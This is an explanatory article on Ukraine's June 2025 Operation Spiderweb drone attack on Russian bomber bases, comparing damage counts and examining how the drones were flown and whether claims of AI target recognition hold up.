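# Operation Spiderweb: Ukraine's 2025 drone attack on Russian bombers and the claims of AI guidance

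## The attack of 1 June 2025 and the damage it did

Operation Spiderweb (*Pavutyna* in Ukrainian) was a covert drone attack on Russia's long-range bombers on 1 June 2025. The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) smuggled small armed drones into Russia and hid them in wooden cabins on the backs of trucks. It hired Russian drivers, who did not know what they were carrying, to drive the trucks towards five airbases. Ukrainian officials said 117 drones were launched. The drones destroyed about a dozen aircraft, most of them bombers that Russia uses to fire cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities.

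Three days after the attack, the Security Service of Ukraine (SSU) claimed in *SSU releases unique footage of special operation 'Spider Web'* that some drones had lost their signal and continued with AI. Journalists went further and reported that AI had found the bombers. If software did choose the aircraft, Spiderweb used autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, against part of a nuclear power's bomber force. Spiderweb was instead an ingenious way to deliver remote-controlled weapons if pilots steered every drone onto its target.

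### The bombers and the drones

A strategic bomber is a large aircraft that carries missiles or bombs over long distances. Russia inherited its bombers from the Soviet Union, which had built them for nuclear war, and now uses them mainly to launch missiles at Ukraine. A cruise missile flies to its target under its own power, so the crew can release it far from Ukrainian air defences. *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the aircraft involved. The Tu-95MS, a propeller aircraft, can carry up to 16 cruise missiles. The faster Tu-22M3 fires the Kh-22, a supersonic missile that Ukrainian defences struggle to stop. The Tu-160 is the largest combat aircraft in the world. The A-50 is a flying radar station that tracks airborne threats and directs fighters, and Russia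 has fewer than ten.

A NATO official quoted in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *NATO says Ukrainian drone operation destroyed 10 to 13 Russian planes* (2025) said the destroyed aircraft were responsible for more than 3,000 cruise missiles that had hit infrastructure or civilian targets in Ukraine. Russia's bomber fleet also has a nuclear role. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Russia keeps about 200 warheads at its heavy-bomber bases, although the bombers do not normally carry them.

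Ukraine attacked with FPV ("first-person view") drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers using the live picture from an onboard camera. They fly only short distances, so the SBU first had to bring them close to the airfields. They also depend on radio, and an enemy can jam them by drowning out the pilot's link or the satellite-navigation signal.

An attack flight consists of a launch, a transit to the target area and terminal guidance, which is the steering in the last seconds before impact. The Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU releases new video from special operation ‘Spider Web’* presents one complete flight, from the roof of a cabin to a Tu-22M3 at Belaya airbase. A person or software can control each stage. An ordinary autopilot can launch a drone and fly it along a set route without analysing its camera images, so proof that software flew the transit would not show that it also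 chose the aircraft to attack.

### From Chelyabinsk to the airfields

President Volodymyr Zelensky said the operation took "a year, six months, and nine days" to plan, according to Jennings's *Ukraine conflict*, a news report for the defence-intelligence company Janes. Most of what the public knows about those months comes from the SBU, chiefly from a television interview with its head, Vasyl Maliuk, which the agency wrote up as *‘Spider Web’ is the result of a unique symbiosis*.

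By Maliuk's account, Ukrainian agents founded a logistics company in Chelyabinsk, a Russian city in the Urals, and rented offices and warehouses near the local branch of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. The company bought five trucks, and its drivers hauled various cargoes, which made the business look real. The SBU stated in *SSU carries out historic special operation in russia’s rear* that the drones entered Russia first and the cabins followed. Agents then hid the drones under the cabin roofs. Each cabin had its own power supply because the drones had to be fully charged on the day of the attack, and the SBU had not ruled out attacking in deep winter.

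*Free but not quite yet* (2026), by the independent Russian outlet Mediazona, supports the drivers' part of the story. It reports that in the spring of 2025 the men accepted what they took for routine jobs moving dismantled prefabricated houses. Maliuk said that the Ukrainian agents had already left Russia when the trucks set off for the airfields. According to CSIS, the drivers had instructions to stop at particular times and places, including fuel stations and lay-bys. On 1 June the roofs opened by remote command, and SBU pilots at a control point began flying the drones. The trucks exploded after the launches, which CSIS takes as a sign that they had a built-in self-destruct mechanism.

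Maliuk said 150 drones were delivered, and Zelensky said 117 were used. The most likely explanation for most of the difference is that the truck bound for Ukrainka airbase never delivered its load, which would have been 30 drones if five trucks shared the 150 evenly. This is an inference from the numbers, and the SBU has not stated it. In its accounts, the SBU lists four airfields and omits Ukrainka.

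### The five bases

Belaya is in the Irkutsk region of Siberia, more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. *Confirmed Losses Of Russian Aircraft Mount After Ukrainian Drone Assault* (2025), from the American defence news site TWZ, identified the remains of three Tu-95MS and four Tu-22M3 bombers in satellite images from 4 June. Most had stood on the flight line or in protective pens among active aircraft, so they were probably in service. A fourth Tu-95MS may also have been damaged. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* cites researchers working from public images and video, who saw burn marks on an aircraft straight after the attack but found that it looked intact by 4 June. They concluded that Russian crews had either replaced it or quickly repaired and cleaned it.

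Olenya, in Russia's Arctic north-west, is about 1,900 km from Ukraine, and Russia had moved many Tu-95MS bombers there, apparently to keep them safe. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) used radar satellite images from 3 June to identify four destroyed Tu-95MS and a destroyed An-12 transport plane at the base. Drones also landed on two Tu-22M3 bombers, which Janes lists only as possibly damaged. Some of the bombers at the bases had missiles under their wings, and a drone flying beneath a Tu-95MS at Olenya filmed a Kh-101 missile.

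The damage at Ivanovo, the main base of the A-50 radar planes, is much less certain. The SBU's video shows drones reaching two of them. TWZ noticed that the domes over their antennas were heavily weathered and that at least one plane was missing some of its engines, and Russia is known to store inactive A-50s at the base. Janes therefore counts both as possibly damaged. They may have been useful for parts, but the footage is poor evidence that Russia lost a working radar plane.

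Dyagilevo, near Ryazan, is a training and repair centre about 470 km from the Ukrainian border. The SBU published video of drones at Tu-22M3 bombers there too, but TWZ found no obvious damage in a high-resolution satellite image of 2 June. The Insider suggests that the drones failed to detonate, or that their impacts caused no fires. Nobody has confirmed a loss at the base.

The attack on Ukrainka, in the Amur region of the Russian Far East, failed. According to Janes, the munitions exploded on the way. Mediazona identifies the man who died on the highway there as the truck's driver, Vasily Pytikov, 62.

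Russia's defence ministry acknowledged the attack the same day, but later summaries have garbled its statement. Janes, for instance, reports that the ministry both claimed success and conceded fires in Murmansk, the region of Olenya. *Kiev stages attacks on airfields in five Russian regions*, from the Russian state news agency TASS, gives a consistent version, in which the ministry said its forces had repelled the attacks in the Ivanovo, Ryazan and Amur regions and that "several aircraft caught fire" in Murmansk and Irkutsk. Those locations match the satellite evidence of burned aircraft. The claim that the attacks were repelled is harder to accept for Ivanovo and Ryazan, where drones plainly reached parked aircraft, and there was hardly any attack in Amur. The ministry gave no number of aircraft lost and reported no military or civilian casualties, which overlooks Pytikov.

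It did report arrests. Four surviving drivers spent a year and four months in pre-trial detention, facing decades in prison on terrorism and explosives charges. The Moscow City Court released them on 16 September 2026, according to Mediazona and Meduza's *Moscow court frees four truck drivers unwittingly used by Ukraine in 2025* (2026), which both relied on the Russian daily *Kommersant*. The Prosecutor General's Office had refused to approve the indictment and conceded that there was insufficient evidence of their involvement. The case went back to investigators, and the drivers have to remain in Moscow.

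### Counting the aircraft

The published totals differ by a factor of four, partly because the sources count different things. An aircraft counted as "hit" may have a hole in its wing or have burned completely. Reuters obtained the American figures from two officials and published them in *Exclusive-Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025).

| Source | Basis | Aircraft |
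|---|---|---|
| SBU, first statement | Its own claim, with types but no itemised list | 41 hit |
| Reuters, from two US officials | Unpublished US assessment | Up to 20 hit, around 10 of them destroyed |
| Novaya Gazeta Europe, from a NATO official | Unpublished assessment | 10 to 13 destroyed |
| TWZ | Satellite images up to 4 June | 10 bombers destroyed, more likely 11 |
| Janes | Satellite images from before and after, matched with video | 12 destroyed, 2 damaged, 8 possibly damaged |
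| The Insider, citing the group CyberBoroshno | Video footage | 22 damaged |

The SBU has consistently given a figure of 41 aircraft but has changed how it describes the damage. On 1 June it said the aircraft had been "hit". On 4 June it said that 41 had been hit and that "most" were beyond repair, although the state news agency's translation, Ukrinform's *SBU releases unique footage of Operation Spiderweb*, says only "a significant number". Maliuk's interview and the Security Service of Ukraine's *June 1, 2025* both describe all 41 as "destroyed". Other Ukrainian officials claimed less. Zelensky said that half of the 41 were beyond repair, and Andriy Kovalenko of the National Security and Defense Council said that at least 13 were destroyed. The largest claim was repeated nonetheless. CSIS, which gives no count of its own, writes both that Ukraine struck more than 40 aircraft and that it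 destroyed more than 40. Kristensen and colleagues, writing about nuclear estimates, warn that reports which keep citing one another can inflate a number in this way.

The twelve aircraft on Janes' list are seven Tu-95MS, four Tu-22M3 and one An-12. The Insider reported that Emil Kastehelmi of the Black Bird Group, a team of open-source analysts, identified the same eleven bombers. These counts use some of the same images, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between wholly separate investigations, but anyone can check the burnt airframes in the images. Janes lists no Tu-160, although the SBU names the type among the aircraft hit.

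Much of the gap between the counts of 12 and 22 comes from the difference between satellite images and video. An FPV drone's camera is destroyed with the drone, and each feed in the SBU's footage cuts out before any explosion, according to an article republished on Portside. Viewers can see a drone reach an aircraft but have to guess what happened next. Some charges may have failed to go off, and some of the targets may not have flown for years.

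Satellite images, by contrast, can undercount the damage. They show burnt wreckage clearly, but shrapnel can cripple a thin-skinned aircraft without leaving a mark visible from orbit. Cloud also delayed the first clear pictures, and by 4 June Russian crews had begun to clear away debris. Twelve is therefore best read as a minimum. The Ukrainian project DeepState counted 25 aircraft attacked in the footage, the highest such count that The Insider cites. By that count, the footage doesn't account for 16 of the SBU's 41 aircraft.

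The choice of count changes how efficient the attack looks. With 117 drones, Ukraine used about three for each aircraft hit if 41 were hit, and about ten for each aircraft destroyed if Janes' count of 12 is right. Neither figure is a success rate for single drones, because pilots could send several at one bomber and the 117 include the drones that flew at Ivanovo and Dyagilevo.

### A third of the fleet, and seven billion dollars

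The SBU also said on the first day that the attack had hit 34% of "strategic cruise missile carriers at the main russian airfields", a figure that was reported worldwide. This is a share of aircraft hit, not destroyed, and of those at certain airfields, not of the whole fleet. Meduza's *A third of Russia’s strategic cruise missile carriers, worth $7 billion, hit* (2025) noted that nobody had independently verified it. Zelenskyy was repeating his own security service's claim when he gave the figure, which UNITED24 Media presented as confirmation in *Zelenskyy Confirms 34% of Russian Cruise Missile Carriers Hit*. Novaya Gazeta Europe reported it as 34% of Russia's military aircraft, which is a much larger claim.

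The 34% figure cannot be a share of the whole bomber fleet as Janes counted it. Jennings lists 129 bombers before the attack, made up of 16 Tu-160, 55 Tu-95MS and 58 Tu-22M3. A 34% share would be 44 aircraft, more than the total on the SBU's list, which also includes radar planes, a transport type and a tanker type. The eleven bombers that analysts could confirm as destroyed are 8.5% of the 129. *Ukraine deals blow to Russian strategic aviation* (Wilk and Żochowski, 2025), written for a Warsaw research institute two days after the attack, put the loss at nearly 10% of the bombers' strike potential. According to StratNews Global's *Germany says Ukrainian strike damaged 10% of Russia’s strategic bombers*, the German general Christian Freuding also estimated that about 10% of the long-range bomber fleet was damaged, and he expected no immediate drop in Russian strikes.

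These lower percentages arguably understate the harm, because many Russian bombers exist only on paper or as stores of spare parts. Ukrainska Pravda's *A dying breed* (2025) gives a nominal fleet of up to 58 Tu-95MS and two estimates of how many could fly: 26, from the defence-industry analyst Pavel Luzin, and 36, from a Ukrainian air force spokesman. Seven destroyed aircraft are 12% of 58, 19% of 36 and 27% of 26. The larger shares hold only if all seven were airworthy. Four of the seven burned at Olenya, where Wilk and Żochowski considered the aircraft fully operational. They considered those at Belaya to be in varying condition.

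The SBU estimated that the aircraft it hit were worth $7 billion, or about $170 million each across all 41. Novaya Gazeta Europe reported that a source gave the BBC a preliminary figure of $2 billion. Both figures are loose measures because the Tu-95MS and the Tu-22M3 went out of production decades ago, so Russia cannot restore its May 2025 fleet by buying new ones.

### The fleet in 2026

The clearest later trace of the attack is in the Federation of American Scientists' yearly estimates of Russian nuclear forces. The federation put the Tu-95MS fleet at 52 in May 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*. Its 2026 estimate is 45, Kyrychevskyi reports in *Russia's arsenal of medium-range ballistic missiles Oreshnik is beginning to look significant*. The difference of seven equals Janes' count of destroyed Tu-95MS, but the new estimate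 is not based on a fresh inspection of the wreckage. Kristensen and colleagues also caution that outside estimates have become less certain since Russia stopped sharing treaty data on its forces.

Only 24 of the 55 Tu-95MS bombers that Russia had at the start of the full-scale invasion were operational in October 2026, according to an analysis by the open-source project AviVector, summarised in The Insider's *Less than half of Russia's prewar fleet of Tu-95MS strategic bombers remains* (2026). Spiderweb explains only part of that decline. Zoria (2026), in *More Russian Tu-95s sit idle than Ukraine destroyed*, reports that the idle aircraft, some without propellers, outnumber those lost to Ukrainian strikes. Of the 24 operational bombers, 22 were about 6,000 km from Ukraine.

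Ukraine has also continued its attacks. In *Tankers, strategic bomber, oil depots and military facilities* (2026), the SBU claimed to have hit another Tu-95MS, this one at Engels airbase in southern Russia. Euromaidan Press' *Russia started war with 41 Tu-22M3 irreplaceable bombers* (2026) reports an estimate by the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express that nine or ten Tu-22M3s remain operational after all losses since 2022. Some of those losses were accidents. The Tu-22M3 that crashed in the Irkutsk region on 15 June 2026 was the third to crash there since 2022.

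## How the drones were flown

At the front, an FPV pilot usually flies by hand and constantly corrects the drone's tilt. That is barely possible over a connection from Ukraine to Siberia, because the video reaches the pilot late and each correction takes more time to reach the drone. The SBU used software on the drone to keep it steady, so the pilot only had to direct where it went.

### The autopilot

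The drones ran ArduPilot, a free, open-source autopilot that hobbyists began in the late 2000s for model aircraft. People now also use it for mapping, farming and search and rescue. 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* identified it within days of the attack, and one of ArduPilot's founders recognised it in the footage. The best evidence is a recording of a pilot's screen. Janes identified the program on the screen as Mission Planner, which ArduPilot users run on the ground to plan a route and follow the flight. Janes also saw waypoints on the display.

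At its most basic, ArduPilot keeps the drone level. Sensors measure how the drone is tilting and turning, and the autopilot speeds up or slows down individual motors to correct any difference from the intended orientation. If no command arrives, the drone holds its heading and height until one does. According to CSIS, this is why ArduPilot suits a slow or unsteady internet connection.

A drone can also fly a route of waypoints that the pilot enters before take-off. Nicholas Weaver, a computer-security researcher who also runs a company developing cheap autonomous drones, explains in *Walking Into Spiderwebs* (2025) that the drone compares its position, normally from satellite navigation, with the next waypoint and flies towards it. On arrival, it either continues to the next one or waits for orders. Borsari (2025), writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank,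 believes that the SBU programmed such routes from the trucks to the airfields, which would have made the drones less dependent on a continuous signal.

People also decide in advance what a drone does when it loses its signal. According to *GCS Failsafe*, a page of ArduPilot's documentation, a drone that loses contact with its ground station can return to its starting point, land or, if it is already flying a preset route, carry on. A drone that continues along its route after losing its pilot is therefore doing something a hobbyist's drone can do.

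If the drone loses satellite navigation instead, the pilot may still see the camera picture and steer, but the autopilot can no longer get its position from satellites. It can fall back on dead reckoning, which estimates the drone's position from its last known position, speed, direction and the time elapsed. Small errors build up quickly. If a motion sensor misreads acceleration by a constant amount *b*, the estimated position is wrong by ½*bt*² after *t* seconds. With an assumed error of 0.1 m/s², the estimate is off by 5 m after ten seconds and 180 m after a minute.

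ArduPilot's *GPS Failsafe and Glitch Protection* gives a similar limit of about ten seconds of accurate position from the motion sensors alone. ArduPilot's *Dead Reckoning Failsafe* describes a function that uses a wind estimate to keep a drone flying for longer, but it sends the drone home, which in this attack would normally have been the truck. If the drone doesn't get there in time, the function lands it.

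Some accounts credit ArduPilot with more than these limits allow. Kawamura (2025), in *現代のトロイの木馬* ("A modern Trojan horse"), a commentary for the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, argues that ArduPilot freed the SBU from relying on satellite navigation. The standard software could not have done that for long. The flight to Belaya that the SBU filmed took about six minutes, far beyond the ten-second limit. The SBU may have modified the open-source code, but a simpler possibility is that pilots used live video to steer by landmarks when the drones could not determine their position.

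None of these functions needs machine learning or involves any judgement about targets. A waypoint is a set of coordinates, so a drone sent to a bomber's parking place would arrive there whether or not the bomber was present. But the drones did have some automation. Butterworth-Hayes writes in *Operation Spiderweb – why telecom networks are the new Trojan Horse* that the attack involved no "autonomous flight control", which is hard to reconcile with the waypoints on the pilot's screen unless the phrase refers only to the choice of target.

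### The link to Ukraine

Most analysts think the drones used Russia's own mobile phone networks. CSIS writes that 4G/LTE connections carried video to the pilots and commands back to the drones, so the SBU needed no pilots or ground stations near the airfields. CEPA adds that the drones had SIM cards installed beforehand and that their signals were hard to distinguish from civilian traffic. Neither cites direct evidence. Janes, more cautiously, notes that Mission Planner can work over 3G and 4G and infers that the pilots may have been in Ukraine. Kawamura also describes a mobile link but relies partly on CSIS and CEPA, so this is not independent confirmation.

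Weaver also concluded from the footage that the drones were flown over the mobile network. Older FPV drones broadcast an analogue picture, which fills with static as the signal weakens. The SBU's videos have no such static, so the link was digital. Weaver ruled out a direct satellite link because no suitable transmitter is small enough for these drones, and dismissed a satellite relay on the truck as needlessly complex. The argument for a digital link is strong, but the argument for the mobile network is weaker, because short-range digital radios also give a picture without static.

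In Autonomy Global's *How Do You Stop a Spider’s Web of Drones?*, Yaniv Benbenisti of D-Fend Solutions gives a rival account, in which the trailers acted as relay stations. The drones in this account exchanged ordinary short-range radio signals with the trailer, which used the mobile network to reach Ukraine. D-Fend sells equipment that detects and takes over drones' radio links, so it has a commercial interest in an account where such a link was the weak point, though that doesn't make the account wrong. Inside Unmanned Systems, a trade magazine, also considered a relay in the cabins possible, but with a satellite connection.

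The trucks' self-destruction is evidence against there being a relay in them. Kawamura writes that the trucks exploded immediately after launch, and if so, a relay would have been destroyed while some drones still had minutes to fly. But Kawamura gives no clock times, and a truck could have exploded after its last drone hit.

Vasyl Maliuk, head of the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU), has said only that the drones had "several types of communication", in the interview written up by the agency and again to journalists in June. That fits either account, since it could mean a mobile connection with a short-range radio as a backup, or more than one modem. Help Net Security's *Public mobile networks are being weaponized for combat drone operations* describes precedents for the latter. It covers Russian FPV-type drones that reportedly used LTE for video and commands in late 2024, including one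 with two 4G modems and a 2G modem. Both sides therefore had reason to know that controlling drones over mobile networks was practical.

Later reporting slightly favours the view that each drone had its own connection. RBC-Ukraine's *WSJ uncovers new details of Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, says the drones themselves carried communication devices that let them be controlled from Kyiv. dev.ua's *SBU engineers have developed special drones for Operation "Spiderweb"* cites SBU sources who said pilots could control the drones in real time from thousands of kilometres away. Neither article names the network used.

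In the SBU's film from Belaya, the drones leave the truck one after another. Kawamura, following the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, attributes this to the local mobile network, which could have struggled to carry dozens of live videos at once. This explanation would also apply to a relay, which would have had to send the same videos to Ukraine.

Russia's communications shutdowns are weaker evidence. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Going dark* (2025) counts 655 shutdowns of internet, mobile data and landline services in Russia in June 2025 and calls the Spiderweb drones "mobile internet-guided". The shutdowns suggest that the authorities feared drones of this kind. But the article also cites Meduza's finding that it is difficult to tell why particular shutdowns took place, so the shutdowns can't establish how the SBU flew its drones.

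Russian mobile networks probably carried the signal over most of the distance, since even D-Fend's account includes them. It is less certain that each drone connected to them directly. This matters for defending an airbase, because switching off mobile service around the runway would cut off drones that connect directly but might not affect a truck several kilometres away that controls its drones by radio.

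### Where the hardware description came from

Many articles also report that the drones carried a small general-purpose computer, a camera and a mobile modem, attached to the autopilot. None of them cites an examination of a captured drone, although the description reads like the result of one.

CSIS gives the description without naming a source. Kawamura cites 404 Media for the computer. Scroll.media's *Spider's Web*, a Ukrainian article based largely on 404 Media's report, attributes the claim about the computer and modem to Russian Telegram channels. Weaver also mentions Russian military bloggers who suspected that the same hardware was used. The description apparently began with these Russian channels and bloggers, and its repetition in think-tank reports adds little to its reliability.

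It may still be correct. Weaver has built prototypes of this kind and thinks the parts would easily fit in the drones, but that shows only that the SBU could have used such equipment.

CEPA identifies the drone as the Osa, made by the Ukrainian company First Contact, and Weaver and Kawamura both consider this likely. NV's *Cobweb architect details how Ukraine's drone strike began as a Moscow mission* describes First Contact as directly involved in the operation. The SBU's claim that its engineers developed special drones doesn't necessarily conflict with this, because they could have adapted an existing model. Maliuk said that the drones looked like ordinary FPVs but were unique.

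### The pilots

On the evening of the attack, President Zelensky said that 117 drones had flown with "the corresponding number of drone operators" (translation from Tyshchenko, 2025, *Zelenskyy on Ukrainian operation targeting aircraft in Russia*). Kawamura and others take this to mean one pilot for each drone, which is the natural reading, but Zelensky did not say that every pilot kept control until impact.

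Maliuk gave more detail three weeks later, in Interfax-Ukraine's *SBU chief on 'Operation Spiderweb'* (2025). He said that the best drone operators of the SBU's Alpha special-operations unit arrived at the control point at five in the morning and gave up their phones. Each was assigned a specific aircraft to attack and had a model of the terrain that showed the buildings and the route, so people had chosen the targets before the drones took off. Weaver, writing before Maliuk gave these details, also thought that people chose the targets, but that the pilots did so after taking over at the last waypoint, picking from the aircraft available.

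All this comes from the Ukrainian government, and no outsider has described the control room. But the SBU was also publicizing its use of AI at the time, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate the pilots' role.

The footage is partial evidence of how the drones were steered. A live picture alone proves little because, as Inside Unmanned Systems points out, a drone that steers itself can also send one. The drones' movements are more informative. Weaver estimated that they flew at about 10 m/s in the longer videos, although the airframe can reach about 40 m/s. One landed on an aircraft's wing, and Hancock (2025), in *We Analyzed New Drone Footage of Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web*, found that two others landed on the radar domes of the A-50s at Ivanovo. Attack drones at the front usually dive at their targets at high speed, but the SBU's videos show slow descents, which Kawamura compares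 to those of a helicopter.

Link delay explains why a pilot would fly like this. It is the time between an event in front of the camera and the pilot's response reaching the drone. If the delay is half a second, a drone flying at 10 m/s moves 5 m before a correction arrives, and one flying at 40 m/s moves 20 m. The domes on the A-50s are about 9 m wide, so the slower drone would travel roughly half a dome's width and the faster one more than twice the width.

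Nobody outside the SBU has published a measured delay. Kawamura suggests two to three seconds but gives no source, and the table shows how much difference that delay would make. The middle row uses the average speed of the filmed flight to Belaya, which Kawamura calculated from about 6 km covered in six minutes.

| Speed | Distance with 0.5 s delay | With 2 s delay | With 3 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
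| 10 m/s | 5 m | 20 m | 30 m |
| 16.7 m/s (60 km/h) | 8 m | 33 m | 50 m |
| 40 m/s | 20 m | 80 m | 120 m |

With a delay of two or three seconds, even a slow drone would overshoot a wing before its pilot could react. The pilot would have to stop the drone, let the autopilot hold it still, make a small movement and wait for the picture to catch up. This method suits landing on the aircraft, which doesn't require precise timing.

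The SBU had apparently practised. Kawamura, again citing Defense Express, reports that in May 2023 the agency launched FPV drones from an unmanned boat to attack the Kacha airfield in occupied Crimea, and learned from the attack how to cope with strong wind and a delayed signal.

The drones may also have flown slowly because they were carrying explosives or because of the wind. Kawamura notes that smoke in the Belaya video was blowing sideways in a strong wind. Flying slowly left less time to find and attack an aircraft. The Osa's battery lasts up to 15 minutes in good weather, so a drone that took six minutes to reach the base had at most nine left. At its top speed of 150 km/h, it could have covered the distance in under two and a half minutes. A pilot who needed time to react had a good reason to fly slowly anyway, but software that needed time to analyse the camera picture might have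 done the same.

Weaver also argues that a fully autonomous attack would have looked different. If the drones hadn't needed pilots or a shared mobile connection, the SBU could have launched 20 at once and given the defenders almost no time to respond. It could also have used fixed-wing drones, which are harder for people to fly but use far less energy. The staggered launches are good evidence against full autonomy, though they don't rule out software that helped in the last few seconds. The choice of quadcopters is weaker evidence, because they can rise straight out of an opened roof and fixed-wing drones generally can't, even if they are autonomous.

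## What is known about AI guidance

The SBU's pilots may have had help from AI, and some of the drones may have flown on without them. Reports about "AI drones" ran together four claims that need different evidence:

1. After losing its signal, a drone continued along a preset route.
2. Software followed a target that a pilot had already chosen (lock-on).
3. Software recognised bombers, or weak points on them, in the camera picture (target recognition).
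4. Drones chose their targets and attacked them with no pilot involved.

With lock-on, the pilot chooses the target. Target-recognition software might highlight an aircraft and wait for a person to decide, or it might steer the drone straight at it.

### The SBU's statement of 4 June

On 4 June 2025, the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) made its public claim about AI in a short passage released with its footage of the attack. The SBU described a control technology "combining autonomous artificial intelligence algorithms and manual operator intervention". It wrote that some drones "switched to a pre-planned route using AI after losing signal", and that the warhead went off automatically when a drone made contact with "a specific target".

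The claim is mostly about navigation. People planned the route in advance, and the drone followed it when the pilot's signal dropped out, which an ordinary autopilot can do. Chatham House's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) credits the autopilot software ArduPilot, not AI, with keeping the drones on their paths during temporary signal losses. The automatic warhead doesn't need AI either, since a contact fuse goes off when it hits any object.

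The SBU may have meant more than a standard autopilot. If a drone also loses satellite navigation, ArduPilot soon loses track of where it is. AI could help by matching the camera's view of the ground with stored images, but this would only establish the drone's position. Valeriy Borovyk, founder of the drone maker First Contact, said in Espreso's *Sophisticated drones, not cheap FPVs behind Ukraine's strikes on Russian bombers* (2025) that the company's Osa drone had "different navigation systems". He did not say what they were or whether the SBU used them on 1 June.

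The SBU repeated the passage almost word for word in the Ukrainian edition of its public report, Security Service of Ukraine (2025). In that version, the warhead fires after *kontaktu* ("contact") with a target that is *konkretno vyznachenoi* ("specifically designated"). The wording doesn't show who designated the target. But the SBU uses the same adjective a few lines earlier for the bombers that the drones set off to attack when the cabin roofs opened, so the phrase probably refers to targets that people had picked before take-off.

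News outlets changed this wording when they translated or paraphrased it. The table compares the SBU's English text with the versions from the state news agency, Censor.NET (*SSU releases unique footage of "Pavutyna" special operation*), Ukrainska Pravda (*Ukraine's Security Service posts video of Operation Spider's Web*, 2025) and Euromaidan Press (*Spiderweb operation*).

| Version | After the signal was lost | At the target |
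|---|---|---|
| SBU, in English | "switched to a pre-planned route using AI" | "making contact with a specific target" |
| Ukrinform | "carrying out their missions using AI based on pre-planned routes" | "engaging a designated target" |
| Censor.NET | "executing the mission using AI along a pre-programmed route" | "identifying a designated target" |
| Ukrainska Pravda | "AI-guided autonomous mode, following pre-planned routes" | "Upon reaching their targets" |
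| Euromaidan Press | "autonomous mode using pre-programmed flight paths and AI algorithms" | "upon reaching designated targets" |

Censor.NET's version makes the largest change, because "identifying" implies that the drone recognized its target, while the original described a collision. Ukrainska Pravda's "AI-guided autonomous mode" is closer to the original, but a reader could easily think that AI chose the target as well as steered the drone along its route. Business Insider went further, writing in a headline that AI was used to "find and strike", although the SBU had not claimed that AI found anything.

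Elsewhere in the English edition of its public report, published about three months after the attack, the SBU said it was "working on" AI that would let drones track and strike targets independently, for instance after losing contact with the pilot. The SBU was keen to publicise Spiderweb, so it would probably have said so if its drones had already done this to Russian bombers. General secrecy about automated targeting doesn't explain the omission, since the same report describes SBU naval drones with machine guns that aim and acquire targets automatically. Still, the report is mainly about 2024, and "working on" could also mean improving something already in use.

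### The museum story

The claim that AI recognised the bombers comes from a different source, the military blogger Clash Report. In a post on the day of the attack, quoted in dev.ua's *AI drones were used to strike Russian air bases*, Clash Report wrote that Ukrainian military intelligence had "scanned Russian bombers" the year before. It had then supposedly trained AI to recognise them and "execute automatic dive attack algorithms". Clash Report added that the results were visible "today". Litnarovych's *Museum Bombers Reportedly Helped Ukraine Strike Russian Air Bases* also relied on Clash Report and placed the training at an aviation museum in Poltava, in central Ukraine, which displays a Tu-95MS, a Tu-160 and a Tu-22M3.

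The Kyiv Post then ran a longer version by Steve Brown, which GIPI republished as *Ukraine Trained AI for Its 'Spiders Web' Airfield Drone Attacks*. Citing the Ukrainian news site Antikor, Brown wrote that military intelligence had taken hundreds of pictures of the museum's bombers from every angle. The article also explains in general terms how AI is trained, from choosing a model to testing it on unfamiliar pictures, but it has no account from anyone involved of what the project did.

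Brown also says Clash Report wrote about the museum training "in July", which must mean July 2024 or earlier. The story is therefore older than the attack. It is also about military intelligence, which belongs to the defence ministry, whereas the SBU ran Spiderweb. The two agencies could have shared pictures or software, but none of these articles cites anyone who says they did. On 1 June, Clash Report seems to have inferred a connection between its earlier story about AI and the attack on the bombers.

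Some of the details fit Spiderweb badly. Clash Report described automatic dives, but the SBU's footage shows slow descents and landings. Litnarovych, following Clash Report, writes that the museum aircraft helped to simulate radar profiles, which would be no use to a drone that steers by camera. Dev.ua and Euromaidan Press' *At least 150 AI-guided Ukrainian drones strike 41 Russian aircraft* reported a second type of drone with wings, launched from small catapults, but the SBU's accounts of the operation mention only FPV drones. These discrepancies suggest that the people who first connected the museum story with the attack knew little about how the SBU had carried it out, though they don't disprove the story.

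Within days, think tanks were repeating the story. Chatham House introduced it with "reports suggest", and CSIS with "reportedly". CSIS also changed it, writing that SBU teams had studied the aircraft and adding the A-50 radar plane, which neither Litnarovych nor Brown lists. Both institutes were passing on press reports, so their accounts are not separate findings.

No named official confirms the museum training in any of these accounts. The dev.ua article quotes President Zelensky only on the number of drones and pilots, the share of bombers hit and the withdrawal of the agents. The photography may well still have taken place, since close-up pictures of real bombers would help planners locate fuel tanks and brief pilots even if nobody used them to train software.

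### Marked photographs and precise hits

CSIS has better evidence than the museum story. The SBU released images of bombers with specific points marked, and its footage shows drones striking those points. CSIS infers that pictures of the aircraft "likely served as training data" for software on the drones, which could have pointed out missile pylons and fuel-tank seams to the pilots. It acknowledges that there is "no public confirmation" of AI-assisted autonomous strikes. CSIS is less careful in its list of lessons, where it states without qualification that "AI-enabled targeting allows low-cost drones to strike with surgical precision".

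CEPA drew a more modest conclusion from the same marks. It says that pilots steered the drones at weak points SBU planners had marked, and that AI may have helped in the last seconds, although there is "no direct evidence" that it did. This reading is better because a pilot aiming for a fuel tank has to know where it is, and the head of the SBU has described pilots preparing with detailed models of the terrain. Marked photographs would be a natural part of that preparation.

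Precise hits would be good evidence for AI guidance only if human pilots rarely achieved them. In this attack, precision was unusually easy for pilots because the bombers stood still and the drones could hover while the pilot chose a spot. The SBU also selected the footage, which it described as "some of the most striking videos" of the attack, so the clips probably make the drones look more accurate than they were on average.

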